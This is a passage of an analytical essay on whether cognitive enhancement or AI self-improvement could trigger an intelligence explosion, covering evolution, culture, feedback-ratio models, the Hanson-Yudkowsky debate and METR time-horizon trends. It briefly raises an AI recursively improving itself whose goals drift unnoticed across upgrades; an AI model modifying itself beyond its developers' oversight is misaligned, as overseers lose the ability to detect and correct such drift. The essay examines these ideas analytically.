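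None of this makes brain size a promising target for enhancement. Yudkowsky points out that a brain 25% larger than average can't automatically produce a superintelligence, because some people already have brains that large. He gives a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and IQ. If the standard deviation of brain volume is about 10%, these people's IQs should average about 11 points above the population mean.

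### Toddlers and apes

The main reply to Yudkowsky's argument is that people achieve more than apes because they learn from each other. A person who had to invent everything alone couldn't build a rocket any more than a chimpanzee could.

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this idea on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half, who had not yet learned to read. The tests took five hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Cultural intelligence' gives toddlers advantage over chimps*. Some dealt with the physical world, such as tracking a reward under moving cups, judging which of two amounts was larger, or choosing a suitable tool. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution.

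The children and the chimpanzees both solved about 68% of the physical problems. On the social problems, the children succeeded about 74% of the time and the apes about half as often. The widest gap was in copying. After watching an adult get something out of a tube in a particular way, most children used the same method, but hardly any apes did.

These results leave open whether human adults reason about objects better than chimpanzees, because children keep improving for many years. The apes also had to learn from a member of another species. Even if copying is what most distinguishes us today, it may not have started the change. The essay *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* points out that people have evolved for about ten thousand generations in surroundings that culture had already altered. Children may be good at copying because their ancestors lived among people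 with useful things to copy.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the fullest case for culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that humans dominate the planet because they accumulate know-how that no individual could work out. One of his examples is Robert Burke and William Wills, explorers who became stranded in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless prepared in a particular way. The explorers left out some of the steps, grew weaker while eating large amounts of it, and died. They were as intelligent as the Yandruwandha and had every reason to think hard, but they lacked a recipe that had taken many lifetimes to develop.

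Small changes in individuals can still have large effects on a culture. Richard Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, mentions work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on how accurately people copy skills. If each learner has a probability *p* of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about 1/(1−*p*) learners before somebody gets it wrong. Raising *p* from 90% to 95% doubles that number from 10 to 20. One reader objected in a comment that the number of skills in the culture need not double, since some are much easier to copy than others.

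If humans pulled ahead in this way, the comparison with apes exaggerates what the engineer would gain. Better copying helped our ancestors because all of them had it. If she alone has perfect recall, the people who learn from her will still make their usual mistakes. She and her unenhanced colleagues also already have access to what earlier generations worked out. But culture increases what a given amount of extra ability can achieve, so a slightly better reasoner who might have improved a hand axe in the Stone Age might improve a rocket engine today.

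Yudkowsky accepts that culture was a great leap but doubts it was the last. People pass on knowledge slowly, by talking and writing, and he suggests that we may have gone only 1% of the way past the threshold of culture. Minds that could copy whole skills to each other would go much further. This is a good reason not to treat human culture as the limit for AI, but it doesn't apply to the engineer, who still has to pass on what she knows in words.

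### What was natural selection selecting for?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano explained the leap differently in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". In a passage Ngo quotes, Christiano says chimpanzee evolution was "not primarily selecting for making and using technology", or for doing science or accumulating culture. Evolution could therefore have gone millions of years without making simple changes that would have made apes much better at these things. Once such abilities began to affect survival, they improved very quickly. Christiano expects AI to improve more smoothly because its developers are always selecting for usefulness.

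In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that we can still learn something about minds from the leap, whatever caused it. A fairly small number of genetic changes enabled humans to do chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics, although nobody's ancestors had survived by doing any of them. He concluded that some small changes to a mind must improve it in many areas at once. Ngo was less sure that the changes were simple. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, partly because culture may not be much use to an animal until its memory and social skills are already good.

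Christiano's argument is about AI, but it is also a problem for the view that the engineer would gain little. Human evolution wasn't primarily selecting for engineering either, since nearly all of it happened before anyone had writing or algebra. If simple changes could make an ape much better at technology because evolution hadn't selected for it, other simple changes might make a human much better at mathematics.

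The best evidence that a single small genetic change is unlikely to turn a person into a superintelligence comes from the mutations people already carry. Each person is born with about 60 new mutations, so the eight billion people alive today carry nearly 500 billion between them. The human genome has about three billion letters, and each can change to any of three others, which makes nine billion possible single-letter changes. Nearly every one that a person can survive has probably happened in somebody alive today, most of them many times, and none has produced anyone recognisably beyond von Neumann. This doesn't rule out changes that require a copy from each parent, or combinations of changes, which are far too numerous to have all occurred.

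### If a better memory is so useful, why don't we have one?

Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg turned this question into a test for proposed enhancements. If an intervention would be beneficial, they ask, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They first published the test in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009) and updated it with van der Merwe in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021).

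Bostrom and colleagues accept three kinds of answer to the question of why evolution hasn't already given us an enhancement. Conditions may have changed, so that a trait whose drawbacks were too great for our ancestors now has smaller drawbacks or is more useful. Evolution may have been unable to produce the trait, as with a titanium skeleton, or may not have had time to spread it. Or we may want something that doesn't increase the number of our descendants, as with contraception. If none of these answers fits, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback. Bostrom and colleagues mention the "Doogie" mice, which scientists genetically engineered to have better memories but which also turned out to be more sensitive to pain.

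Evolution can also miss an improvement if the small steps towards it bring no benefit. The human appendix is of little use and can kill if it becomes infected, but Bostrom and colleagues report that a smaller appendix is more prone to infection. Because natural selection works by small steps, it may be unable to get rid of the appendix even though having none would be better, whereas a surgeon can remove it in one step. Evolution might also have missed a larger working memory if it only became useful after several parts of the brain had changed together.

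The most obvious reason for a small working memory is that a larger one would need more energy. A newborn's brain uses about 60% of the baby's energy, which was a serious burden when food was scarce. The engineer's brain uses about 400 calories a day. Even if doubling her working memory raised this by a tenth, less than half a banana a day would supply the difference. Bostrom and colleagues therefore think that enhancements are promising when their main drawback is the extra energy they require.

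But energy may not explain why evolution didn't give us more working memory. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* argues that better thinking may not need more brain tissue, because a brain can put existing areas to new uses. If so, evolution could have improved our working memory without our needing more food.

Distraction may provide one. In 2001, Andrew Conway, Nelson Cowan and Michael Bunting had people listen to a voice in one ear and ignore a voice in the other, which at one point said the listener's name. Of those with low working memory capacity, 65% noticed their name, compared with 20% of those with high capacity. Someone who shuts out irrelevant sounds that well would do fine in an office, but might once have failed to hear a predator. Bostrom and colleagues similarly argue that concentration matters more at a desk than it did on the savannah.

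That would make it reasonable for the engineer to want a larger working memory. But she couldn't justify it just by saying that evolution doesn't make electronic implants. Bostrom and colleagues insist that such an argument works only if evolution couldn't have produced the trait by any means, and evolution could presumably have enlarged working memory by adding brain tissue.

A similar answer applies to perfect recall. Forgetting was useful to our ancestors, who had far fewer facts worth remembering than we do. But perfect recall may impair other mental abilities, and a change of environment wouldn't prevent that. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* cites evidence of trade-offs between long-term memory and working memory, and between keeping memories stable and being able to revise them. If the engineer gained perfect recall but could hold only three chunks in working memory instead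 of four, she might reason less well than before.

Writing gives people some of the same benefit and easily passes the test. One reader of the essay *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques* observed that evolution couldn't have given us smooth, erasable patches of skin and ink glands in our fingers.

Of the possible enhancements, better reasoning has the clearest explanation for why evolution hasn't already provided it. The essay points out that people judge a danger by how readily they can recall examples. This worked well when a story about a lion meant a lion was nearby, but it works badly when the news reports a shark attack hundreds of miles away. A band of 50 hunter-gatherers was too small to run a trial with 1,000 participants, and few of our ancestors died because they misstated a probability. Some of our errors may have been useful, since people who think too highly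 of themselves can be more persuasive.

This fits the fact that forecasters benefited from a short training course. But people can learn to reason better without any change to their brains, so the ease of improving reasoning is weak evidence about how easily the brain itself could be improved. The essay adds that if our ancestors did well without accurate probabilities, learning to state them may not help much except on problems that obviously call for them.

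### The costs of having more

The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued in 2011 that more of a mental ability isn't always better, even for the task it seems to help with. A forager picking berries has to decide when to leave one bush for the next. Suppose that after *t* minutes she has picked a fraction 1 − e^(−0.6*t*) of the berries, and that the next bush is five minutes away. She gathers the most berries per hour if she leaves after about three minutes, with 83% of the berries picked. She gathers 28% fewer per hour if she leaves after one minute, and 36% fewer if a drug makes her so focused that she stays for ten.

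Many mental tasks also require people to drop one approach and try another. Hills and Hertwig cite a 2005 experiment in which the stimulant modafinil improved performance only among people with lower IQs. People who already focus well may not benefit from focusing harder.

An improvement can also make its owner worse at something else. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for larger or smaller brains and reported in 2013 that the two groups differed in brain size by about 9% after two generations. The large-brained females did better on a test of distinguishing numbers, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced 19% fewer offspring in their first brood. So larger brains were easy to breed and made some of the fish cleverer, but natural selection would normally have worked against them because of these drawbacks. The engineer, who isn't short of food and may not want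 more children, might accept such drawbacks.

Small enhancements should harm survival less than large ones. If evolution has already found the best balance for survival, any change is a loss, but near the top of a smooth peak the loss grows with the square of the change. A change one tenth as large causes a hundredth of the loss but still gives about a tenth of the gain in ability. The case for adding half a chunk to the engineer's working memory is therefore stronger than the case for adding four.

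Yudkowsky thinks small changes improved our ancestors' minds, but he warned in 2009 that brains are not built for upgrades, because each part evolved to work with the other parts as they are. His example is Williams syndrome, in which people lack a small piece of chromosome 7. The back of their cortex is smaller than usual, but the front is largely spared. They often speak fluently and are unusually friendly to strangers, but they struggle with arithmetic and shapes. Yudkowsky adopts the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's explanation that signals from the front of the brain dominate because the rest is too weak to balance them. Enlarging the front of a healthy brain might upset the balance in a similar way.

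Enhancements could also do more serious damage. *Genomic trade-offs* discusses the idea that some of the genetic changes behind human intelligence also contribute to autism and schizophrenia. Yudkowsky worries most about a series of upgrades, because each one takes the brain further from the conditions its parts evolved for. If each upgrade had a 90% chance of doing no serious harm, the chance of getting through seven safely would be only about 48%.

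His warning is compatible with his view of human evolution. Changes arose in millions of individuals and natural selection kept the few that worked, whereas the engineer has one brain and can't replace it if an upgrade goes wrong.

### Which limits would a digital mind escape?

Other limits come from neurons themselves. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* explains that signals have further to travel in a larger brain, and that thicker nerve fibres carry them faster but use more energy. Doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use but makes signals only about 40% faster, so doubling the speed takes about four times the energy.

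Packing smaller neurons closer together would shorten the distances, but neurons can't shrink much further. They signal by opening tiny valves called ion channels, which heat can also open at random. A normal fibre has enough channels for these random openings to average out, but in a fibre less than about 150 to 200 nanometres wide, a single one can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest fibres probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred.

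Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist who helped calculate these figures, doubts that brains face a hard limit and expects diminishing returns instead. The limits also apply mainly to making brains bigger or faster, so their wiring could still be improved. Scientific American describes a 2009 study in which people with more direct connections between brain areas had higher IQs. But long connections take up space and energy, so the engineer couldn't add many of them without a trade-off.

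A digital mind would escape some of these limits but not others.

| Limit on a human brain | Would it limit a digital mind? |
|---|---|
| It runs on about 20 watts | Hardly. A single AI chip can use 700 watts or more, though electricity and cooling cost money |
| It has to fit through a birth canal | No |
| Its signals travel at about 100 metres per second at most | Much less. Signals in cables travel about two million times as fast, though moving data between chips still causes delays |
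| Its smallest parts misfire at random | Partly. Very small transistors can be unreliable too, but engineers can correct errors and redesign the chips |
| Its parts depend on each other | Yes, if it is a copy of a brain or a trained neural network |
| It has to choose between persisting and giving up | Yes |

The remaining limits come from the tasks or from the way a mind is organised. A digital forager would also waste time if it stayed too long at one bush. Artificial neural networks also face a version of the trade-off between stable and flexible memory. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that after a small network had learned one set of sums, it quickly forgot them when it learned another. Developers can reduce this problem, for example by mixing old examples with new ones, but this takes extra work.

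A digital mind's greatest advantage may be that it can survive a failed upgrade. Its developers can test each change on a copy and go back to the previous version if the copy gets worse. If nine upgrades in ten do no harm, they would need about eight attempts on average to get seven safe ones. But this works only if the tests reveal the damage. Yudkowsky suspected that some kinds of madness would take a long time to show, and that a mind whose goals changed a little with each upgrade might not notice the change.

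## Would each gain in intelligence make the next one easier?

A series of upgrades would lead to superintelligence only if each one made the next possible. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good argued that this would happen with machines. Once somebody had designed a good enough machine, he wrote, people could use it to design a better one, and an explosion would follow. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and these could design better ones still.

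The argument begins with a machine that already far surpasses everyone at everything, and the enhanced engineer doesn't. It also doesn't specify how much better each machine would be than the last. Suppose the first machine could design one that was 1% better, which could design one that was 0.1% better, and so on. Every machine would be an improvement, but the total gain would be little more than 1%.

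### From intelligence to the ability to design it

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply the missing step in *The Singularity* (2010). He imagines people building an AI that is, say, 10% more intelligent than they are. If it is also 10% better at designing minds, it can build another that is 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. Chalmers calls this link between intelligence and the ability to design minds the proportionality thesis. The thesis doesn't have to hold forever. If a superintelligence is 100 times as intelligent as a person, 49 rounds of 10% gains would be enough to reach it.

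But the returns might diminish. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain that allows only a 5% gain, which allows only a 2.5% gain. Even if that series went on forever, the total gain would be about 21%. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle within the design process. But he expects the gains to grow, if anything, because small differences between designers can produce large differences between their designs. His example is Alan Turing, who helped create the computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance.

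In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad finds this example weak because it comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. It therefore provides little evidence about the fiftieth round. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design intelligent systems. Likewise, an enhancement could make the engineer more intelligent without making her any good at designing minds.

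Chalmers offers a partial answer by saying that the argument works for any ability that helps to produce more of itself. Programming might be one, if good programmers can write programs that are better at programming. We should then expect an explosion in programming ability, and in other abilities only if they improve along with it. Chalmers finds such improvement more plausible for scientific ability than for the ability to be happy.

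### Adding up the gains

Yudkowsky describes this as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much intelligence a mind gains when it uses its extra intelligence to improve itself. We can express the answer as a feedback ratio, *f*, which is the size of the next gain divided by the size of the gain that made it possible. If the first gain is 10 points, the second is 10*f*, the third is 10*f*², and so on. If *f* is below 1, the gains add up to 10/(1−*f*) points, which is 20 points if *f* is 0.5 and 100 points if it is 0.9. If *f* is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

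| Feedback ratio | Total after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 41 | 65 | 99 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 500 | None |
| 1.1 | 61 | 159 | 11,639 | None |

After five rounds, it would be hard to tell a ratio of 0.9 from one of 1.1, especially if the measurements were rough. By the fiftieth round, the series with a ratio of 1.1 would have gained more than a hundred times as much as the other.

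These points come from an assumed scale on which equal steps are equal amounts of intelligence. Nobody has such a scale, and IQ scores can't replace it because they only rank people. The ratio also depends on the scale. If four successive minds score 100, 200, 400 and 800, each gain is twice the last, so *f* is 2. If we count doublings instead, each gain is the same, so *f* is 1. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure. The measure therefore has to match something we care about, such as which problems a mind can solve.

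Yudkowsky sketches cases for low, middling and high returns. Returns would be low if each step of improvement took exponentially more computing power. For example, if the gain is the base-ten logarithm of the effort, 1,000 units of effort produce a gain of 3, and reinvesting those 3 units raises the gain only to 3.001. The middling case is based on the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for many decades while people reinvested what they discovered. Yudkowsky favours the case for high returns, which is that an AI could reinvest its discoveries in a larger or faster brain, as people have never been able to do.

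### When progress depends on the level reached

With a feedback ratio, each gain makes the next one possible. Economists more often assume that the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached:

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*ᵏ

*I* is intelligence on the assumed scale, *t* is time, and *c* sets the overall pace. The exponent *k* determines how strongly current intelligence affects the speed of improvement. In the table, a mind starts at 100 points and initially improves by 10 points a year.

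| *k* | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 19 years | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 200 | 290 | The same number of points each year |
| 0.5 | 156 | 225 | 380 | More points each year, but a falling percentage |
| 1 | 165 | 272 | 669 | Exponential: the same percentage each year |
| 1.5 | 178 | 400 | 40,000 | Reaches infinity after 20 years |

The number 1 is a threshold in both models, but only a constant feedback ratio below 1 puts a ceiling on intelligence. With an exponent below 1 in the equation, intelligence keeps growing, because even a mind that is no cleverer than it was last year keeps making discoveries. In this respect the equation seems closer to real research, since people have improved AI for seventy years without becoming much cleverer themselves.

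Nobody should take the infinity literally. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field does, since something would stop the growth first. An equation of this kind can still fit well for a while. Thorstad mentions a famous model from 1960, based on past growth, in which the world's population (now a little over eight billion) would become infinite by 2026.

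### Could the engineer improve herself?

With perfect recall, the engineer could remember every paper she had read about the brain and still not know how brains work or how to alter one. Much of what she would need to know isn't in any paper. I. J. Good thought that even designing the first ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both.

Two of her three possible enhancements also can't be repeated, because perfect recall can't be made more accurate and error-free weighing of evidence can't be improved. Only working memory could in principle keep growing with each round.

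She would also be only one researcher among many. Suppose 1,000 people, including her, are developing brain implants. If a larger working memory makes her 1.4 times as productive, the group's total effort rises by 0.04%. If all 1,000 people get the implant, the total rises by 40%, and a second implant that would have taken ten years takes about seven. This feedback won't speed up development for long, though, if each implant is much harder to develop than the last.

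The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang raised a more basic doubt in a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". He questioned the idea that a person with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise someone else's IQ from 300 to 350, arguing that smart people have no known way to make themselves smarter. A 2013 Econlib post had similarly objected that even very intelligent people who spend their lives studying intelligence don't seem to get any smarter.

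Chiang's claim is slightly too strong. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that each extra year of schooling raises IQ by about one to five points. Average scores also rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century. But these gains don't seem to have made further gains easier. Better-educated generations have not found ways to educate their children faster and faster, and scores have fallen among Norwegian men born after the mid-1970s.

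*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a reply to Chiang, suggests taking smaller steps. A teacher with an IQ of 300 may be unable to produce a student with 350, but 301 is easier to imagine, and fifty such steps would add up to the same gain. This assumes that the fiftieth step is about as easy as the first. If the first step adds one point and each later step adds 0.9 times as much as the one before (a feedback ratio of 0.9), the total will never exceed ten points. Gaining fifty points would require a ratio above 0.98.

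The reply is more convincing for AI. Developers have often made AI systems more capable by giving them more computing power, without understanding the networks that result. So a mind may not need to understand intelligence to increase it. The engineer can't do the same because she has no way to attach a second brain to her own.

Even in software, a self-improvement may happen only once. Chiang discusses compilers, which translate the code that programmers write into instructions a computer can run. If a compiler makes programs faster, programmers can use it to translate its own code, and it will then run faster too. Repeating this step produces the same program, so the first gain leads to no further gain and the feedback ratio is zero.

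Chalmers makes a related distinction between methods of creating intelligence that are easy to extend and those that are not. People create human-level intelligence by having children, but getting better at conceiving them would not produce geniuses. Copying a brain into a computer more exactly would not make the copy more intelligent either. A learning algorithm is more promising, because programmers can usually improve it or train it for longer. Chalmers suspects that enhancing people while keeping a biological brain at the core would be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) also thinks that physical and biological limits probably rule out infinite growth in intelligence from drugs or genetic engineering.

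### How long does one round take?

A process with a high feedback ratio can still be slow if each round takes a long time. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones. At that ratio, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 rounds. In Fermi's reactor this took two minutes, because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, as fragments of the split atoms decayed. If the reaction had reached the same ratio without the late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

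Ord argues that researchers have neglected the corresponding quantity in AI, which he calls the generation time. If every round takes at least some fixed minimum time, only a limited number of rounds can happen before any given date, so intelligence can't become infinite by then, however large each gain is. It could still grow faster than exponentially, which Ord considers the normal result when gains grow quickly and rounds don't keep getting shorter.

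The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the opposite case in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on them take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. After four years the number of doublings would be infinite. In Ord's terms, nearly all of the explosion comes from shortening the rounds.

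The table applies different round lengths to the 49 rounds that Chalmers's argument needs for a hundredfold increase in intelligence, at 10% per round.

| Length of a round | Time for 49 rounds |
|---|---|
| 25 years, as for a human generation | 1,225 years |
| Always two years | 98 years |
| Two years at first, then half as long each time, but never under three months | 15 years |
| Two years at first, then half as long each time, with no minimum | Just under 4 years |

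Gene selection is slow because the children have to grow up and learn the science before they can help with the next round. Even selecting several generations of embryos in quick succession would count as only one round of feedback, because embryos can't do research. That round could still produce a large gain. A commenter on Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper expects that a moderately expensive programme of selection could, within a generation, produce many people smarter than anyone who has ever lived. It would take decades to find out whether those people could repeat the improvement.

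An emulated brain is a computer simulation detailed enough to behave like a particular person's brain. If it ran at 100 times human speed, it could do a year's thinking in under four days. Its operators could also test changes on copies. However, nobody has emulated a human brain, and the first emulation might run more slowly than a human brain. It would also be as hard to understand as the brain it came from.

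AI models have the shortest rounds of improvement of any system we can study now. Designing, training and testing a major new model usually takes months, while a change to the software around it may take days. Thinking faster shortens only part of this process, because researchers still have to wait for training runs to finish. New chips take years to develop and manufacture.

The engineer's own rounds would be much longer. If a new implant became available every five years, she could have six between the ages of 40 and 65. With a first gain of 10 points and a feedback ratio of 1.1, she would gain 77 points in total. With a ratio of 0.9, she would gain 47. At the higher ratio, her total gain would have no limit if the rounds continued indefinitely, but she would be old before that made much difference.

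### Is there one thing to improve?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone could improve intelligence all at once. In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), he imagines a person who discovers a theory of how to make things better. They use it to improve their health, wealth and work habits, as well as the theory itself. After several rounds, they can take over the world. The story sounds silly because we have little reason to think that a useful general theory of "betterness" exists. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is a similar word, covering many useful abilities that are usually hard to improve all together.

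Hanson allows an exception for removing a handicap. If a drug has left someone barely able to think, taking it away will improve nearly everything they do. Repairing the harmful mutations that Grace describes might help the engineer in the same way, though only once.

Language models are evidence against Hanson's view. Developers improved many abilities together through fairly general methods, such as using more computing power and training on answers that a computer can check. The improvement was uneven, as Hendrycks and colleagues' scores showed, but it didn't require a grand theory of intelligence.

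Hanson had already argued with Yudkowsky about self-improvement in a series of 2008 blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In one, Hanson describes an imaginary company called UberTool that secretly improves a set of tools, uses them to make better ones, and plans to continue until it can dominate most industries. He asks what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

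Hanson's real-life example is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968, his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. Few people have been so far ahead with such a general technology. Yet the team did not become radically more productive, even at making tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concludes that a useful tool requires thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

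Yudkowsky replies in the same debate that Engelbart's work lacked "recursivity", meaning that its output did not turn quickly enough into an input for the next round. This could happen if better tools sped up only a fifth of a team's work. Doubling the speed of that fifth would raise output by 11% of its original level, a second doubling would add 6.5%, and a third would add 3.6%. The feedback ratio would be a little over one half, and the team could never gain more than 25%, because the tools wouldn't speed up the other four fifths. An AI that improved its own thinking might speed up a much larger share of the work.

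Hanson doesn't deny that AI could change the world quickly. Yudkowsky cites his prediction that the world economy could double in between a month and a year. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces his description of the "local" explosion he doubts, in which a small team and one AI system start with a tiny share of the world's resources and quickly improve the system after finding one big innovation. The enhanced engineer would need an even more local explosion, since she would have to do it alone.

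### Do the ideas run out?

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he expects good ideas for improving it further to become harder to find, as they have in other fields. The number of new drugs American regulators approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by 2014 each unit of research was 18 times less productive. Thorstad argues that the decline comes from the problems rather than the people working on them, so AIs doing research would face it too.

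This is a serious objection, but AI could respond to harder problems by supplying more researchers. Ord explains how with a common model of technological progress:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ*A*^(1−β)

In this application, *A* is how efficiently AI systems use computing power, and *L* is the amount of research labour. The constant δ sets the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and β is above 0 because ideas become harder to find. If labour stays constant, the exponent on *A* is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. But if AI systems do the research, doubling their efficiency lets twice as many of them run on the same computers. Labour then grows in proportion to *A*, so the exponent on *A* becomes 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β.

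From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, growing about three-million-fold, while the research effort needed to sustain that pace grew only 18-fold. If AI researchers had been running on those chips, and their number had grown with the number of transistors, there would have been far more of them than the work required. These figures suggest that the decline in productivity Thorstad cites would not have been enough to stop the feedback.

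Bottlenecks might have stopped progress from accelerating even with millions of extra researchers, who would still have had to wait for the same mines, factories and power stations. Thorstad argues that a single step that nobody can speed up is enough to slow the whole process. One commenter on Harris's summary replies that AI research has several inputs that can partly replace each other. If data is scarce, for example, developers can look for algorithms that need less. Substitution makes bottlenecks less likely, but it doesn't help when the scarce input is time for an experiment to run.

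Another commenter points out that growth accelerates in standard economic models even when ideas become harder to find, provided that AI can do most useful work and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. Thorstad answers that his paper is about intelligence, not the economy. Ord partly supports him. He calls such a process a "labour explosion" because it may produce more workers, or faster ones, without making any of them cleverer. The engineer couldn't take part in one, because thinking more efficiently would not create a second copy of her.

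Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, weather prediction and several other fields, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, raises the question of whether designing better machines is like chess in this respect.

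The chess evidence depends on how skill is measured, however. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so as the best programs gained an average of 43 points a year, the ratio of their expected score to a fixed opponent's grew exponentially, by about 28% a year. Nobody knows whether the ability to design minds grows more like the rating or more like this ratio, and the case for an explosion is much stronger if it grows like the ratio.

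### What would "unlimited" improvement mean?

In *Self-improving AI*, the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall (2007) asked whether there is a level of ability, which he called universality, at which a program can improve itself without limit. As evidence against it, he noted that programs that tried to extend themselves had always got stuck, that chimpanzees would never build a chimpanzee-level AI, and that people don't show runaway self-improvement either. But he could see no upper limit to what science as a whole can learn. An individual may get stuck in a mistaken way of thinking, but somebody else can try a different one.

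Hall concludes that unlimited feedback would require a community of AI systems at the level of research scientists, so it would begin more slowly than many people imagine. He also wonders whether the average person is just below the threshold for such feedback. A sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might simply get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 might improve itself exponentially.

If Hall is right about the threshold, a modest enhancement could make an enormous difference to a mind just below it. But about 30 million people worldwide, or one in 260, have an IQ of 140 or more, and none of them has set off runaway self-improvement. Perhaps the threshold matters only for minds that can edit and copy themselves. In that case, the engineer wouldn't cross it by gaining 25 points.

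A mind could also improve without limit but too slowly for an intelligence explosion. Suppose the gains are 10 points, then 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on. The feedback ratio is always below 1 but keeps rising towards 1, and the total eventually passes any number. It reaches 52 points after 100 rounds, 75 after 1,000 and 144 after a million.

Hutter therefore distinguishes an intelligence explosion from an intelligence singularity, which would mean reaching infinite intelligence in a finite time. He thinks the laws of physics probably rule out a singularity. But today's computers are so far from the physical limits that an enormous change could happen before they reach them.

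He also distinguishes intelligence from speed. If a simulated society and the whole world around it ran twice as fast, its members wouldn't notice. People outside would see them achieve twice as much each day, though every thought would be the same as before.

Hutter says that a human brain connected to computers might take part in an intelligence explosion, but that only the artificial part would explode and the biological part would eventually become superfluous. If the engineer kept connecting computers to her brain, most of her thinking would eventually take place outside it, and she would have much more than a modest enhancement.

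## Is AI progress speeding up as AI does more AI research?

Until recently, the argument for an intelligence explosion had no data behind it, because no machine did enough research to speed up work on its successors. AI companies now use their models for much of the work of building new ones, so people can begin to measure how much this speeds up progress. The best outside estimate is that Anthropic has improved its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before, mostly because of AI. This is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but weaker evidence that progress will keep getting faster, since the speed could double once and then stay there.

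### How long a task can AI finish?

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They timed skilled people on software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and worked out the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour, though the model may finish it in minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives the shorter horizons at which models succeed 80% of the time.

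In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also found that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

Ord suggested in 2025 that a model's horizon reflects its error rate. If a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work, a one-hour horizon means a 50% chance of failing per hour, and a 27-hour horizon means a chance of about 2.5%. On this account, a model can get a much longer horizon just by making fewer mistakes and catching more of them.

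The trend has steepened. The first three doubling times in the table come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025).

| Period | Time for horizons to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR's estimate of November 2026 | About 110 days | 10 times |

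It is less clear that the trend has steepened during 2026. After METR updated its tasks early that year, a post called *METR Time Horizons* already put growth at about ten times a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. By November, growth had not slowed, but it was still only about ten times a year.

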